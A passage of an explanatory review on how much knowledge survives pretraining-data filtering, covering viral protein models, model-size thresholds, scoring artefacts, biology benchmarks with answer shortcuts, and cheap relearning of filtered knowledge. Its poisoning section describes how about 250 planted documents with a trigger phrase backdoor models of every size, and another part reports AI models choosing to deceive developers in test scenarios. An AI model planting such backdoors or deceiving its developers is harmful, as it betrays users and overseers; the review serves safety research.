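The mutation test followed the same pattern. Filtering lowered the largest model's average correlation on viral experiments by 0.124. The correlation fell by 0.342 for Retroviridae, the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline, but by just 0.018 for the influenza family. A developer who looked only at the average might overestimate how much filtering had weakened the model's predictions about influenza mutations.

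Training on some virus families also did little to improve predictions about others. When the researchers removed only the families that infect humans, or only those that infect organisms with cell nuclei, models with 650 million weights got worse mainly on the removed families. The floor for a virus family therefore depends more on its close relatives in the corpus than on how many viruses of other kinds remain.

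### Zero shared information is not zero knowledge

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, explain mathematically why complete filtering can leave a model able to do the target task. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that someone draws a sample of safe documents, S, and independently draws a sample of harmful documents, H. A developer removes all of H and trains a model on S. The weights then depend only on S and on choices that have nothing to do with H, such as the seed. Examining the weights can't help anyone guess which documents were in H, so

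I(H; weights) = 0.

This is a statement about a particular sample of documents. Suppose that S and H both consist of random multiplication problems. A model that trains on S may learn to multiply and solve every problem in H, but its weights still can't be used to tell which problems H contained. Similarly, the shared information between a model and a removed set of virology papers could be zero even if the model had learned much of their content from general biology texts.

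The result also depends on the two samples being independent. In a real corpus, news stories summarise research papers and textbooks copy from one another. The permitted documents therefore contain some information about the removed ones, so even the shared information is probably above zero. Proving that it was exactly zero would show that the filter worked, but a developer would still need to test what the model knows.

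### What a corpus without humans would contain

The first difficulty in testing proposals to build AI without models of humans is creating a control model trained on no data about people, because people wrote nearly all text. Protein sequences, records of programs playing games against themselves, and physics simulation output contain very little about people. But a model trained only on such data couldn't read a question in English, so no written test could measure what it knows about humans.

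Any English text in a corpus carries information about people. English has separate pronouns for people and things, and verbs such as "promise", "envy" and "pretend" describe what people do and feel. A corpus of pure mathematics and science, as in the STEM AI proposal, would contain much less of this information. It would still reveal what human readers find difficult, because textbook explanations of difficult material are longer. There is no clear point at which the amount of text about humans reaches zero, and without a control model trained on no such text, nobody can measure the floor of what a model knows about humans.

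Researchers can still run the experiment on narrower subjects. They could remove everything about particular people, psychology experiments or a method of persuasion, and compare the result with a model that never had those documents. The best test questions would have arbitrary answers, such as names, dates and measurements. A model could probably infer from novels that people hate losing money, but not exactly how much more they minded a loss than they enjoyed an equal gain in a particular experiment. However, such questions barely test the general ability to predict and manipulate people, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant worry about. That ability is also what a model is most likely to learn from the remaining documents.

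### Corpora from before AI

Knowledge of AI is easier to study, because people wrote a great deal before it existed. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They asked it about historical events from before and after the cutoff. Under their strict criterion, the best-scoring version correctly recalled 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones, about one in 1,168.

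That one answer suggests that the training data included some text from after the cutoff. The researchers traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library catalogue had dated by their first issue. The low rate isn't strong evidence that leaks were rare, because a model that recalls only one in 16 of the events before its cutoff would also fail to recall most of what had leaked.

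A larger model had clearer leaks. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931. Despite a filter for anachronisms, it could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. With example Python programs in its prompt and a hundred attempts at each problem, it could also solve a few simple programming problems. All of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model trained on text from before digital computers can therefore score above zero on a programming test.

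Training a model only on old text doesn't isolate the effect of removing text about AI. It also removes everything else that happened after the cutoff, and scanning errors in old books make the model worse. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, and it did better on general knowledge than the model trained on old text. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Old books also contain the idea of a thinking machine. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) discusses whether machines might become conscious.

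### Removing AI from a modern corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed text about AI from a modern corpus. Their blocklist covered general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human beings, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. They aimed to preserve basic knowledge of AI, so the filtered corpus wasn't meant to be a zero-dose control.

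Models with 6.9 billion parameters chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios where an AI could either behave well or do something like deceive its developers. This tested their choices rather than their knowledge. On questions based on articles, the model trained on unfiltered data picked the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered data did so 31% of the time. On questions based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. Guessing would give 50%, so the filtered model preferred good behaviour. That preference may come from the remaining text about AI or from text about how people ought to behave.

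A third model was trained on the unfiltered corpus plus invented documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of its data. It picked the bad action 51% of the time on the article questions and 40% on the textbook questions. The three models are the nearest thing to a dose series for text about AI, but they don't lie on a single scale, because the added documents were artificial and covered the same scenarios as the article questions, and the filter had removed favourable text about AI as well as unfavourable text. No published experiment seems to have trained models on several known doses of text about AI, or about humans, and then tested their knowledge of the subject.

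Such an experiment would also have to control what models learn after pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a widely used pretraining corpus, but occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in a set of examples for teaching models to follow instructions. A developer could therefore remove every mention of AI from the pretraining data and then put thousands back when training the model to be an assistant. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their model's example answers from old books. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie began to write in the style of modern list articles.

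A dose series would suit questions about AI whose answers are arbitrary and come from documents, such as who built a model or how a named safety test works. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes an existing test of situational awareness that asks models to recognise text they wrote and to identify the setting in which someone is using them. A dose series would not suit these tasks, because a model might learn to do them without reading about AI. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models could describe behaviour that further training had given them. Filtering out documents about AI would not remove that source of self-knowledge.

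## How model size and corpus size move the curve

Most dose-response experiments use small models, because researchers have to train a new one for every dose. Developers who want to apply the results usually have a larger model and a larger corpus. Suppose a filter leaves 4,000 target documents among 400 million, and a model with one billion weights learns nothing measurable from them. On a corpus ten times as large, the same filter will leave about 40,000. The share of target documents stays the same, but the count rises and the new model is probably larger too. Whether the new model also learns nothing measurable depends on whether the higher count or the larger model size matters.

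### When a larger corpus dilutes the target

In the image study by Friedrich and colleagues, the response depended on the share of unsafe pictures, not their number, at least among models trained for the same number of steps. *Hubble* describes a related comparison for language models. The researchers trained models with 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora, randomly assigning each text between 0 and 256 copies. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

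For the same number of copies, the model trained on the larger corpus remembered less on nearly every test. Sixteen copies are about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 31 billion in the larger, so the model has more time to forget between copies. The researchers recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. This could also work for residual documents if the extra data contains none. But a web corpus usually grows by adding more of everything, including the target subject, so the residual documents would not be diluted.

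### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Research on data poisoning, which means planting documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour, suggests that dilution doesn't always help. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They used three seeds for each combination, which made 72 models in total.

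The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model, trained on its usual amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest. A developer who judged the risk by this percentage would have expected the largest model to be about 20 times safer.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of planted documents from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of planted documents switched language about equally often. When the researchers instead planted examples during fine-tuning, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

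When the researchers changed the amount of text and kept the model the same, the number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the corpus. A larger model may learn from fewer planted documents, which would offset their dilution in a larger corpus, but that can't be the whole explanation.

### Why share matters in one experiment and count in another

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a model generates unsafe pictures, and a model that imitates its training data will generate more of them if they make up a larger share of that data. The trigger phrase appeared only in planted documents, so every training text that contained it continued with nonsense, however much other text there was. Facts are similar to the trigger phrase. If all the residual documents about a disease give the same incubation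 period, adding a million pages about football doesn't give the model a competing answer.

The 250 planted documents also all taught the same simple association, whereas 250 residual documents might state 250 different facts. The experiment shows that a model can learn something it encounters a few hundred times in 260 billion tokens, but not that it would learn everything in 250 varied documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

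Their test may also have hidden some dilution. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was over 200 for every model by the end of training, so a larger corpus could have weakened the association without making the attack fail. The tests in *Hubble* covered texts with only a few copies, where a small drop in memorization is easier to see.

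The frequency of exposure probably matters too. In the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues, when biographies were common, only the number of exposures mattered, but when they were rare, models did not learn them even after 3,000 exposures to each. In the poisoning experiment, the smallest model trained on a planted document about every 48 million tokens. Models of similar size began to learn biographies at one exposure every 400 million tokens, so the planted documents were probably frequent enough that only their number mattered. Most of the texts in *Hubble* appeared billions of tokens apart, so forgetting could have had a larger effect.

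The effect also depends on where the documents fall in training. The language-switching behaviour slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. Models also needed more planted documents when many of them arrived in the same batch, possibly because each batch produces only one update to the weights. The documents that a real filter misses are usually scattered throughout training, so no long stretch of clean text follows them and few share a batch.

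For facts, a developer needs to know how many times the model will train on each one and how far apart those exposures are. Neither the number of residual documents nor their share of the corpus is enough on its own.

### Larger models have lower thresholds

A larger model can learn a lot about a subject from a corpus that leaves a small model with almost no knowledge of it. Gu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 32 billion tokens. With the share of biographies in the corpus held fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. A larger share moved the jump to a smaller model size.

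The threshold frequency for learning a fact is proportional to 1 ÷ M^1.152, where M is the number of weights and 1.152 is a measured exponent. A model ten times larger has a threshold lower by a factor of 10^1.152, or about 14, so it can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

The table applies this to the threshold of one exposure every 400 million tokens, which the biography experiments suggest for models with 410 million weights. The last two columns show how many times a fact at the threshold would appear during training, first if every model trains on a trillion tokens and then if the amount of text grows with the model.

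| Weights | Tokens between exposures at the threshold | Exposures in 1 trillion tokens | Exposures at 20 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 400 million | 2,500 | 21 |
| 4.1 billion | 5.7 billion | 176 | 14 |
| 41 billion | 81 billion | 12 | 10 |

The last column barely changes because the number of exposures at the threshold is proportional to M ÷ M^1.152 = 1 ÷ M^0.152. When the model and the amount of text both grow tenfold, the threshold share becomes 14 times lower, but the number of exposures falls by only 30%. The formula therefore also predicts a nearly constant count when developers scale model and text size together.

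This is a problem for the developer with 40,000 residual documents if the new documents repeat the same facts as the first 4,000. The larger model would then get ten times as many exposures to each fact, and its threshold is slightly lower, so a fact that was at a tenth of the threshold in the small model would be above the threshold in the large one.

By the same formula, if a better filter removes half of the remaining copies of a fact, the fact stays below the threshold for a model about 1.8 times larger. If the filter removes nine tenths of them, the model can be about 7.4 times larger.

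These numbers are illustrations more than forecasts. The exponent and the starting point come from different experiments, both with invented biographies, and the largest model in the table is 100 times the size of the starting model. The theory behind the formula predicts an exponent of 1.283, which would lower the threshold by a factor of 19 instead of 14. The theory also assumes that the model has trained long enough to learn whatever is worth storing. Ten exposures may be too few, just as 100 planted documents were too few in the poisoning experiment.

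### Other evidence on model size

Experiments on word-for-word recall show the same trend, but the effect is smaller. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 83 billion tokens of educational web text and old books, with some book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. The 1-billion-weight model needed about 64 exposures to recall substantial parts of an excerpt, the 3-billion-weight model about 32, and the 8-billion-weight model about 16. After 128 exposures, the largest model could reproduce 8,000 tokens perfectly from a 50-token opening for 248 of 500 excerpts, the middle model for three, and the smallest for none.

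Xu and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might need only two or three exposures. A power law fitted to their figures for the smallest and largest models gives about four. Both estimates extrapolate far from rough numbers, since Xu and colleagues tested exposures only in steps of two. On this trend, a model ten times larger needs about five times fewer exposures, compared with 14 times fewer for the biographies. The two rates needn't agree, because reciting a long passage is a different task from answering a question about it. *Hubble* also reports that models with 8 billion weights remembered texts from fewer copies than models with 1 billion.

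Model size hardly mattered in the image study. Friedrich and colleagues also trained an image generator three times as large, with 3.6 billion weights, at two of their doses. With no unsafe pictures in the corpus, 16.3% of the larger generator's outputs were unsafe, compared with 16.6% for the smaller one. When unsafe pictures made up 1.2% of the corpus, the shares were 19.7% and 20.6%. The unsafe pictures thus added 3.4 percentage points for the larger generator and 4 for the smaller, a difference that chance could explain. However, a threefold range is narrow, and 96,000 examples may be enough for an image generator of either size to learn what an unsafe picture looks like.

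In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues mixed invented tasks into a web corpus at controlled frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on it. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

The researchers studied the cause in much simpler networks trained on 32 mathematical tasks. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. This resembles the knapsack comparison Gu and colleagues used for facts. A small network fills up with features of the common tasks, and training it for ten times as long didn't reduce its loss further.

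In one test, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then gave the network a concentrated batch of it. Small networks learned a little from each batch and lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Larger networks kept more and built on it with the next batch. Once a large network has learned the common tasks well, further training on them changes its weights only slightly, so it overwrites less of the rare task. This supports the suspicion that forgetting and competition for capacity are partly the same thing.

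The result matters for filtering because a small model may fail to learn from residual documents that a larger model would learn from. If the small model only learned more slowly, a developer could discover the problem by training it for longer. But Huang and colleagues argue that a smaller model cannot learn some of what a larger one learns, even with unlimited data. Their experiments concern tasks, however, and a single fact in a residual document may be easier to learn.

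### Why filtering can still look better in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. This seems to contradict the findings above because they measured effectiveness differently, by the slowdown in learning. The slowdown is how many times more computing power a filtered model used than an unfiltered one would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, it was 7,000 for token filtering and 30 for document filtering, and it was lower for smaller models.

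The slowdown is easier to picture as a reduction in model size. In these experiments, training text grew in proportion to model size, so computing power grew roughly with the square of model size. Document filtering therefore left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, and token filtering left it about as good as one with 20 million. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extrapolating to unfiltered models smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained, which makes its exact value less certain than the direction of the effect.

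The slowdown can grow with size even as larger filtered models learn more. Suppose that the loss on medical text is 10 ÷ C^0.1 without filtering and 10 ÷ C^0.05 with it, where C is computing power in arbitrary units. The filtered model's loss still falls as C grows, but an unfiltered model needs only √C to match it, so the slowdown is C ÷ √C = √C.

| Computing power | Loss without filtering | Loss with filtering | Slowdown |
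|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1,000 |

The slowdown rises from 10 to 1,000, even though the filtered model predicts medical text better at each step. It improves more slowly than the unfiltered model, so the gap between them widens. Rathi and Radford report real curves of this general form, in which filtering made the loss on medical text fall less steeply with scale. Maiwald and colleagues saw a similar widening as they trained their larger protein models for longer.

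The slowdown is the right measure of how much difference a filter makes, but it can't show that a model is safe. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is dangerous no matter how much more an unfiltered one would know. Here the absolute level was reassuring too, since even the largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. But those models had 1.8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

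### Documents that slip through in very large models

Rathi and Radford worry that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get through the filter or from a few examples in its prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights. Shilov and colleagues raise the same concern about mislabelled documents and cite the poisoning result as evidence that small absolute amounts can matter.

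The evidence on rare tasks and repeated passages makes this concern more plausible, though the largest models in those experiments had 4 and 8 billion weights, and none of them learned a hazardous subject from residual documents. Such a subject requires many connected facts, and a very large model might learn the few that the residual documents repeat but miss others it needs. But it would also know more about neighbouring subjects, so it might be better at filling in the gaps.

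The ability to learn from little text also helps the developer. Rathi and Radford tried removing more and more of the corpus, up to half of all tokens, to catch more medical text with the same classifier. This harmed performance on other subjects, but larger models could learn enough about those subjects from the remaining text. A developer with a very large model can therefore partly offset its lower threshold by filtering more aggressively. Rathi and Radford also expect filtering to stay useful if the trend does reverse, because a model that knows little about a subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, which would give a monitoring program more to detect.

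Shilov and colleagues tested a technique that confines target knowledge to weights that the developer later deletes. It may work better despite missed documents as models grow. When they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million weights, less of the effect of missed Spanish text leaked into the remaining weights. These models are far too small to show whether the trend continues.

### Using a small model to judge a larger one

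A residual level that is harmless in one model is more likely to be harmless in a smaller model trained on the same corpus than in a larger one. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small part of the training data may be almost no help in predicting a larger model's. The small model scores the same whether the dose is just under its threshold or a thousand times lower.

The developer can learn more by raising the dose in the small model. Suppose the final model has 70 billion weights and the test model has 1 billion. With an exponent of 1.152, the threshold frequency is about 130 times lower in the final model. The developer could put target documents back into the test model's corpus until each fact is 130 times as frequent as it was after filtering. If the test model still does no better than its zero-dose control, the level left by the filter has roughly the margin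 that the formula requires.

That margin is very uncertain. The trend in word-for-word memory implies a factor of about 17 for the same change in model size, and the theoretical exponent of 1.283 implies about 230. The test also works only if the small model can learn the subject, so its unfiltered baseline must score well above the floor. A small model may fail to combine facts into a working procedure at any dose, in which case we can't learn what a larger model could do by raising the dose.

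A developer could check the extrapolation by training at two or three model sizes. Each size would need both a filtered model and a zero-dose control, because larger models predict target text better even without target documents. If the gap between the two grows with size, the residual documents are starting to matter. Rathi and Radford trained filtered models over a 30-fold range of sizes but had no zero-dose controls, so their results can't show how much of the improvement on medical text came from documents their filter missed.

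## How the choice of test changes the curve

Comparing a filtered model with a zero-dose control only helps if the test can detect a difference between them. Both models may score zero on a strict test even though one has learned much more than the other. On an easy test, a model that is only good at guessing may get a high score. The scoring method also affects the shape of the curve, so the same models can appear to have a threshold on one test but not on another.

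### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests count an answer as right only if every token is correct. Suppose that each answer is five tokens long and that a model gives each correct token a probability of p. If the tokens are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵.

In the table, which uses invented numbers, p rises by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in the dose.

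| Target documents left in | Probability of each correct token | Answers with all five tokens right | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.001% | 2.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.2% | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 17% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 59% | 0.11 |

On a test of 100 questions, the models at the two lowest doses would probably get none right, while the model at 1% would get about three right. A researcher might conclude that there is a threshold between 0.1% and 1%, although p rises just as much below the supposed threshold as above it. The loss shows no sign of a threshold, since it falls fastest at the lowest doses.

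The tokens in a real answer aren't independent. Once a model gets the first part of a name right, the rest is usually easy, so accuracy rises less sharply than p⁵ implies. For single-token answers, accuracy is p and the apparent threshold disappears.

Researchers first argued about this effect in connection with model size. They use the term "emergent abilities" for tasks that large language models can do but smaller ones seem to fail completely. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, considers these abilities notable partly because results from smaller models don't easily predict them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the sudden jumps come mainly from the scoring. They had GPT-3 models add pairs of four-digit numbers. The share of correct sums jumped as the models got larger, but when the researchers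 counted the errors in each answer instead, the same answers improved smoothly. On a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the reported jumps involved either exact matching or picking the right option from a list. Schaeffer and colleagues also created new jumps in image networks by changing the score.

The arithmetic is the same whether p rises because a model is larger or because it trained on more target text. A threshold in a dose-response curve is therefore weak evidence if it comes from exact matching alone.

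### Jumps that remain under other scores

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with up to 32 billion weights and tested them at many points during training. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering subjects from history to computer science, accuracy stayed near 25% until a model's average loss on its training text fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The probability that the models gave to the right option, which can rise gradually even while accuracy stays at chance, began to improve at the same point.

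The same models had to write their own answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Their accuracy rose smoothly from the start, even though the test required an exact match. So all-or-nothing scoring doesn't always create a jump, and a jump can remain even with a continuous score. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how hard the questions are.

Other evidence also indicates that some jumps are real. In the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues, the jump also appeared in the loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact matching on addition problems with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Models trained with different seeds still fell into separate clusters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some,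 but not all, of the reported jumps.

A continuous score can also hide a real threshold, because it may improve before the model has learned any answers. Du and colleagues noticed this with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject but always puts 70% on one arbitrary option and 10% on each of the other three. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it becomes less confident and gives every option 25%, the score improves to 0.75, although the model still doesn't know which option is right. Loss on target text has a similar weakness, since it falls as soon as the model learns which words are common in the subject.

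Researchers can guard against both mistakes by scoring the same answers in several ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible, varying the prompts, and separating easy questions from hard ones, because mixing them can also create an apparent threshold. For filtering experiments, a good score seems to be the probability a model gives to the correct answer on questions about single facts. This probability can rise before accuracy does, and it depends less on how well the model has learned general vocabulary than loss on whole documents does.

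### How much knowledge a score at chance can hide

Even without a misleading score, every test has a detection limit. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.25 + 0.75k.

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000) = 1.37 percentage points.

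For a one-sided 95% bound, the developer multiplies the standard error by 1.645 and gets 2.25 points. If the model's true accuracy were above 27.25%, it would score 25% or lower less than 5% of the time. The largest k compatible with a score of exactly 25% is therefore 2.25 ÷ 75, or 3%, so a model that scores at chance on 1,000 four-choice questions may still know about 3% of the answers.

Free-response questions, where the model writes the answer itself, have a much lower limit because lucky guesses are rare. If the model gets none of 1,000 such questions right, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%.

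| Number of questions | Four-choice test, score exactly at chance | Free-response test, no correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.95% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.003% |

On the multiple-choice test, the limit shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so a developer would need 100,000 multiple-choice questions to match the sensitivity of 1,000 free-response questions. Comparing the filtered model with a zero-dose control, instead of with the score expected from guessing, raises the multiple-choice limit from 3% to about 4% if luck affects the two scores independently.

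If the unfiltered baseline scores 43%, it can answer about 24% of the questions without guessing, so with a limit of 3%, a filtered model at chance could retain an eighth of the baseline's knowledge. If knowledge falls in a straight line with the dose, every dose below an eighth of the original would produce scores compatible with chance, and the researcher might report a threshold that doesn't exist. Schaeffer and colleagues saw something similar in the arithmetic tests, where some of the smaller GPT-3 models seemed unable to do the task at all, but every model scored above chance on a larger set of problems.

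Free-response questions have the lower limit, but they miss partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options scores 50% on a multiple-choice test, yet it may never produce the right answer unaided. Free-response scores also fall as answers get longer. If answers are five tokens long and the tokens are independent, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 31% gets only 0.3% of the answers right.

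Rathi and Radford used both formats on their models with 1.8 billion weights. On two multiple-choice medical exams, the models scored near chance whether the filter had removed whole documents or single tokens. The researchers then asked the models common health questions and had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answers. They reported that token filtering made the answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a much weaker effect. Some of the filtered models' answers were mostly coherent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer who relied on the exams alone could have concluded that document filtering had removed nearly all the medical knowledge.

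### Shortcuts in a biology test

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a filtered model knows. The clearest example comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and practice questions. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two blocklist terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. Their weak filter was identical in the first stage, but in the second it removed only those documents that a classifier also flagged, which was 5% of that stage's documents.

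The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. The questions are meant to be harmless but to test knowledge closely related to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. When they showed three other language models only the answer options, the models picked the right answer between 50% and 55% of the time.

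The researchers therefore made two revised sets. They made the first by dropping the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868 "robust" questions. The second was a cloze test with 1,076 questions, in which the prompt never shows the options together. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Random guessing would still score 25%.

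| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| 868 robust | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Changing the test to a cloze format made much more difference than removing the shortcut questions. Removing those questions lowered the filtered models' scores by five to seven points, but it lowered the baseline's score even more. The filtered models kept 54% to 58% of the baseline's margin above chance on the full test and about half on the robust questions. They came close to chance only on the cloze test, where the model with the weak filter kept 16% of the margin and the model with the strong filter kept none.

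One possible reason is that many shortcuts remained. A question was removed only if all three models guessed its answer without seeing the question. From the published figures, the best guesser of the three must have picked the right answer on about 34% of the robust questions this way, which is close to what the filtered models scored when they could see the questions. That model had 70 billion weights, so it may have guessed better than the filtered models would. O'Brien and colleagues could check this by giving their own models only the options. If the filtered models still scored about 34%, guessing would explain their whole margin. If they scored lower, the rest could come from knowledge of ordinary biology or from documents the filter missed, and the study had no zero-dose control to tell these apart.

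Another experiment also suggests that multiple-choice scores partly reflect skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal calculations in whatever way best produced correct answers to 32 practice questions. This raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the cloze test. The researchers suspect that the alteration taught the models better rules for choosing between options, and 32 questions are unlikely to have taught them much biology.

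The researchers also considered whether the filter had removed so many practice questions that the filtered models were unused to the format. To find out, they trained the baseline and the model with the weak filter on nearly 99,000 more documents with multiple-choice questions, after removing any that contained blocklist terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap of about ten points remained. The filtered models' low scores don't seem to come from general weakness either. On MMLU, the baseline scored 44.9%, the model with the strong filter 43.2%, and the model with the weak filter 44.8%.

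The cloze test is the best evidence that filtering removed the knowledge, but it isn't very sensitive, because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. With 1,076 questions, the result for the strong filter is compatible with a model that retains up to 14% of that margin, and the result for the weak filter with one that retains up to 35%. Both figures assume that a model without the knowledge would score 25%. A zero-dose control might score higher or lower, because some wrong answers may sound more natural than the right ones.

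### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model can also answer correctly because the information is in its prompt. To separate this from stored knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of biology papers. The tested model was given only the question and options in the closed-book version, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the baseline did well on the open-book test.

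A filtering dose-response curve should use closed-book scores, because a model can score well on an open-book test by reading and using the supplied passage, even if the filter missed nothing. Search tools and long prompts that include material on the subject raise the same problem. Maiwald and colleagues raise a similar concern about protein models that look up related sequences while making a prediction. Such a model could get information about viral proteins from the lookup, even if it had never trained on any.

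Evaluators still need both scores to judge how dangerous a model is, because a person could paste in a paper or connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for hazardous information doesn't need the model to find it. But the model could still help them understand it.

A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. On the open-book test, filtered models with circuit breaking failed to give answers that were in the prompt. On closed-book questions, even the unfiltered model with circuit breaking scored as if it lacked the knowledge. The researchers then trained that model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and its scores on hazardous biology quickly rose again. The articles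 had little to do with hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already. The same training didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

### Relearning tests

In most relearning tests, researchers train a finished model further on text about the target subject, rather than on unrelated articles, and measure how much training it needs to match the unfiltered baseline. A model that catches up very quickly may have had hidden knowledge of the subject.

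O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on papers related to biological weapons for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining did. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the papers did not speed up relearning.

That is still a small amount of training in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the most anyone would need to recover the lost performance, and estimate that such a run costs about $50 in computing time. Suitable text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and their accompanying collections of papers cost over $200,000 to create, and text on truly dangerous methods would probably take more expertise to assemble.

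The protein models were cheap to retrain too. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered model with 3 billion weights on the viral proteins left out of its original training data. It predicted viral sequences as well as the unfiltered model after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI, at an estimated cost of $47 to $79. At the same rate, retraining models with 35 million weights or fewer cost less than 15 cents. Larger models learned more from each step but needed more training overall, because filtering had left them further behind the unfiltered models.

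### Why relearning needs a control

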